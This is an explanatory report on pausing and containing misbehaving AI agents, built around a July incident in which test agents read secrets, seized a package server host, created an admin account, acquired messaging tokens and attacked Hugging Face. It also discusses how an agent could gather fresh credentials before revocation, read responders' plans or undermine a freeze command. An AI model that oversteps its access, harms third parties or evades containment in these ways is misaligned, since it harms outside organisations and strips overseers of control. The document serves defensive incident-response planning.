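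The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes a severity scale that could fill part of this gap. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems already in use, and Level 5 means that control has fundamentally failed and few ways to contain the system remain. The scale could help governments compare incidents, but it is a poor trigger for pausing an agent because staff often can't tell in the first half hour whether an incident is isolated.

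### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI's second security incident in July shows what a slow decision can cost. The times below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual requests to identity services | – |
| 14:43 | Agents have read 956 secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine underneath the package server | 3 h 56 min |
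| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account on the package server | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:34 | Agents solve one of the test's challenges | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs | 5 h 34 min |

The alert came at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The company's timeline doesn't show when anyone first read it, so the delay may have come from slow investigation, slow notification or both.

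If the alert had paged staff at once, OpenAI's later 30-minute rule would have given them until 12:33 to rule out a real problem or pause the activity. That is 2 hours and 10 minutes before the secrets were read, by OpenAI's account. If the notification had taken another half hour, as OpenAI's separate target allows, the deadline would have been 13:03, still 1 hour and 40 minutes before the secrets were read.

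This comparison assumes that an alert from an ordinary security tool, like the one on 19 July, would also page the teams, and that somebody would answer. OpenAI describes the rule as part of its system for monitors that read agents' reasoning.

It also assumes the teams would know what to pause. OpenAI linked the alert to ExploitGym only later, and agents in more than one run were active that day. At 12:33 the teams might have had to pause every workload that could use the package server's accounts. Without the tools OpenAI is now building to halt runs by type, that would have been a much harder decision than stopping one test.

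A pause could have prevented only what the agents had not yet done. OpenAI gives one time for the agents' reading of the secrets and doesn't say when they started. But the agents gained control of the host and created the administrator account long after either deadline, so a working pause would probably have prevented at least those two actions.

### What a false alarm costs

A rule that pauses agents whenever staff are unsure will also interrupt healthy ones. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often alerts are real and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

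Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *h* the harm per hour from leaving a misbehaving agent running, and *c* the harm per hour from pausing a healthy one. While staff investigate, leaving the agent running does *p* × *h* of harm per hour on average. Pausing it does (1 − *p*) × *c*, because a pause does harm only if the alert is false. Pausing does less harm on average whenever *p* is greater than *c* / (*c* + *h*).

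The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that pausing the support agent costs the retailer $200 an hour in delayed replies, and that a misbehaving agent would cause $20,000 of harm an hour. If 5% of alerts are real, leaving the agent running costs an average of $1,000 an hour and pausing it costs $190. The retailer should pause unless the chance of a real incident is below about 1%.

The answer changes if the retailer counts only its own losses. If $18,000 of the hourly harm falls on other companies whose systems the agent is attacking, the retailer's own expected loss from leaving the agent running is only $100 an hour, so pausing looks too expensive. This is a good reason not to let the company that runs the agent set the threshold alone. In July, for example, much of the harm fell on Hugging Face.

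The answer also changes when a pause is very expensive. If pausing an agent that controls a factory line costs $50,000 an hour and the potential harm is still $20,000, pausing makes sense only when the probability that the alert is real is above about 71%. The operator would do better to lower the cost of a pause by preparing to run the line without the agent.

The formula is based on harm building up steadily, but an agent can do nothing harmful for hours and then read hundreds of secrets at once. The formula also leaves out the effect of false alarms on staff. If the retailer had 20 alerts a month, 19 would be false, and pausing the agent for half an hour each time would cost $1,900. If tired staff then dismissed the one real alert and the agent ran for a day, the harm would be $480,000, as much as about 21 years of false pauses. Better alerts are therefore worth paying for, even when each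 pause costs little.

### Who may pause and who may restart

Each group that might act on an alert has limitations. Security staff are usually on duty and can cut connections, but they may not know what the agent was supposed to be doing. The team that runs the agent knows which tasks a pause would interrupt but has a reason to want the work to continue. Alignment researchers can judge an agent's reasoning, but few companies employ any, and fewer have them on call at night.

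The model provider can refuse the agent's requests, which stops the agent even if the retailer has lost control of its own machines. But the provider can't see whether the refunds were justified. It also has to check that the person asking for the shutdown works for the retailer, so the two companies should agree in advance on contacts and a way to confirm them.

In its example table of roles, the Coalition for Secure AI makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out the decision, lawyers are among those consulted, and the communications team is informed. The table does not include the agent's owner or an alignment researcher, although the Coalition tells organisations to adapt it. Consulting lawyers makes sense before a company withdraws a product, but it is too slow for pausing one run.

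The Coalition also divides work between providers and customers. Providers build in standard safeguards and secure the servers that run the model, while customers control the prompts and detect incidents. The retailer is therefore responsible for noticing that its agent has gone wrong, even though it can't examine the model.

OpenAI says it will clarify who decides on pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, imposing other containment measures, coordinating notices to affected parties and approving a return to service, and which teams must take part. Its August report lists these decisions but does not name who will make them. Staff who are paged for the most severe alerts can already end the experiments concerned.

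Pausing and restarting an agent should need different permissions. Anyone on call should be able to pause an agent without asking, because a wrong pause usually does little harm and is easy to reverse. Restarting should need agreement from three people: someone from security who has checked that the attacker's way in is closed, someone who has tested the agent's behaviour, and the agent's owner. In a small company, one person might have to fill two of these roles, but the owner shouldn't approve a restart alone.

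A decision to leave an agent running after it has crossed a boundary should need the same three approvals. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop, and OpenAI doesn't report that anyone reviewed that advice. Requiring those approvals would have given someone from another team a chance to ask what the message board was for. But one cautious person can then hold up useful work, so managers should set a deadline for reviewing each pause, though not for lifting it.

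The company also needs a plan for when nobody answers. NIST suggests that the caller try again, wait perhaps 15 minutes, then contact the response team's manager and keep moving up through management until someone responds. Three unanswered levels at 15 minutes each would take 45 minutes, longer than OpenAI now gives a paged team to rule out a real problem. If an agent's work can wait, pausing it automatically is better than adding more people to call.

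Staff need to practise these decisions. The Coalition recommends discussion exercises every quarter, and Dehghantanha recommends drills that record how long containment takes. RAND has run a similar exercise for governments, called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, in which players acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response.

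### A channel the agent cannot read

Responders need to talk to each other without the agent knowing. During the July attack, this would have been difficult on Hugging Face's usual messaging platform. At 21:06 UTC on 11 July, agents confirmed that they had a working user token for the platform. By 16:28 the next day they also had a working application token, and OpenAI reports that they then had every type of token the platform used.

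OpenAI says that agents accessed the platform but doesn't report that they read any discussion of the response. But someone with a user's token can generally read what that user can read, which might include the plan for shutting the intruder out. An agent that learned its credentials would stop working at noon could collect others before then.

An agent might also be able to send messages if the token permits it. In July, one of OpenAI's agents treated another agent's "GO" as authorisation to attack. A responder could similarly believe a forged message saying that an alert was false and the test could resume. Responders therefore need an out-of-band channel for giving orders as well as for keeping secrets.

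Besides meeting in person or using paper, responders could telephone each other or use another messaging service, as long as they don't log in through the company's identity service. They should keep the phone numbers on paper, because the intruders at Petro Rabigh changed numbers in the company's contact lists. They should also keep AI assistants that summarise calls or search messages out of the channel, since these may run on the same accounts or feed the same stored data as the agent.

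An out-of-band channel makes record-keeping harder because decisions made by phone leave no automatic log. One person should write down each decision and its time. The stop command also needs a separate route.

### The support agent in two orders

Suppose the retailer gets its alert at 14:00, when the support agent has an access token valid until 14:40. The team either follows a playbook written for stolen passwords or pauses the agent first. It takes the same five steps in both cases, one every five minutes. A revocation again takes five minutes to reach every identity server.

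| | Credentials first | Pause first |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Revoke the refresh token and cancel the account for the monitor's feed | Send the stop command |
| 14:05 | Isolate the machine | Block the agent at the secrets store and database |
| 14:10 | Send the stop command | Copy the memory and logs |
| 14:15 | Copy the memory and logs | Isolate the machine |
| 14:20 | Block the agent at the secrets store and database | Revoke the refresh token and cancel the feed account |
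| **Result** | | |
| Agent working unmonitored | 5 minutes | None |
| Stop command | Never arrives | Works |
| Working context | Lost if the software exits before 14:15 | Kept |
| Thief with a copied access token can use the secrets store | Until 14:20 | Until 14:05 |
| Thief with the refresh token can use the package server | Until 15:05 | Until 15:25 |

When the team starts with the credentials, the monitor stops receiving records of the agent's actions while the agent still has a valid access token and the database password. If the agent issues one small refund every ten seconds, about 30 refunds go out in those five minutes without appearing in the monitor's feed. Isolating the machine then blocks the stop command, so the agent may carry on if the team later reconnects the machine.

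Pausing first also carries a risk, because a thief who holds the refresh token can renew access for 20 minutes longer. By then the secrets store and database reject all requests from the agent's account, but the thief can still use the package server. If that server were as poorly protected as OpenAI's, the thief could do harm in those 20 minutes, and the team should block the agent's account there as well.

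Part of the difference comes from when the team blocks the secrets store rather than from the pause. If the credentials-first order started with that block, it would no longer be at a disadvantage against a thief with a copied access token, but this change wouldn't restore the monitor or get the stop command through.

### A combined sequence

For most incidents involving an agent, a team can combine the best parts of these approaches:

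1. Switch off automatic restarts and pause the agent, preferably by freezing its machine from outside. Pause other copies that may be affected.
2. Call the rest of the team through the out-of-band channel, and freeze the queue of new tasks.
3. Block the agent's access to the secrets store, databases and shared services such as package servers.
4. Save the agent's memory, record and logs where it can't reach them.
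5. Isolate the machine, leaving the monitor and stop command connected.
6. Revoke credentials, starting with whatever can create new ones, and replace them only when the agent can't collect the replacements.
7. Remove the cause, then test the repaired system and the agent's behaviour.
8. Restart gradually, with approval from security, the person who tested the agent and its owner.

The person who receives the alert can begin the pause alone, before anyone knows the cause. The first three steps should take minutes at a company the size of the retailer. Saving evidence may take much longer, which is acceptable once the agent has stopped.

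If an outsider is using a known password to do damage now, the team should cancel that password first, unless malware may react to the cancellation.

The team also needs a different order when it can't trust the pause. After 15:59 on 19 July, agents had full control of the machine underneath OpenAI's package server, so they might have interfered with any freeze command that relied on software there. Responders should then cut the machine's network connections from outside the machine, block shared services at the same time and, if necessary, turn off the power. They may lose the evidence in memory, but evidence collected on a machine under an agent's control is hard to trust anyway.

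An agent that runs equipment or is halfway through moving a patient's prescriptions should reach a safe state before it is paused. If the provider runs the agent's loop, the retailer should block the agent's access to the retailer's database while waiting for the provider to answer, because getting an answer may take longer than setting up the block.

When an agent has entered another organisation's systems, the team should warn that organisation as soon as the agent is paused, before copying logs or working out the full cause. Pausing the July agents would not have cancelled the Hugging Face credentials they had stored in an outside account. Only Hugging Face could cancel them, and it first needed to know which ones the agents had taken.
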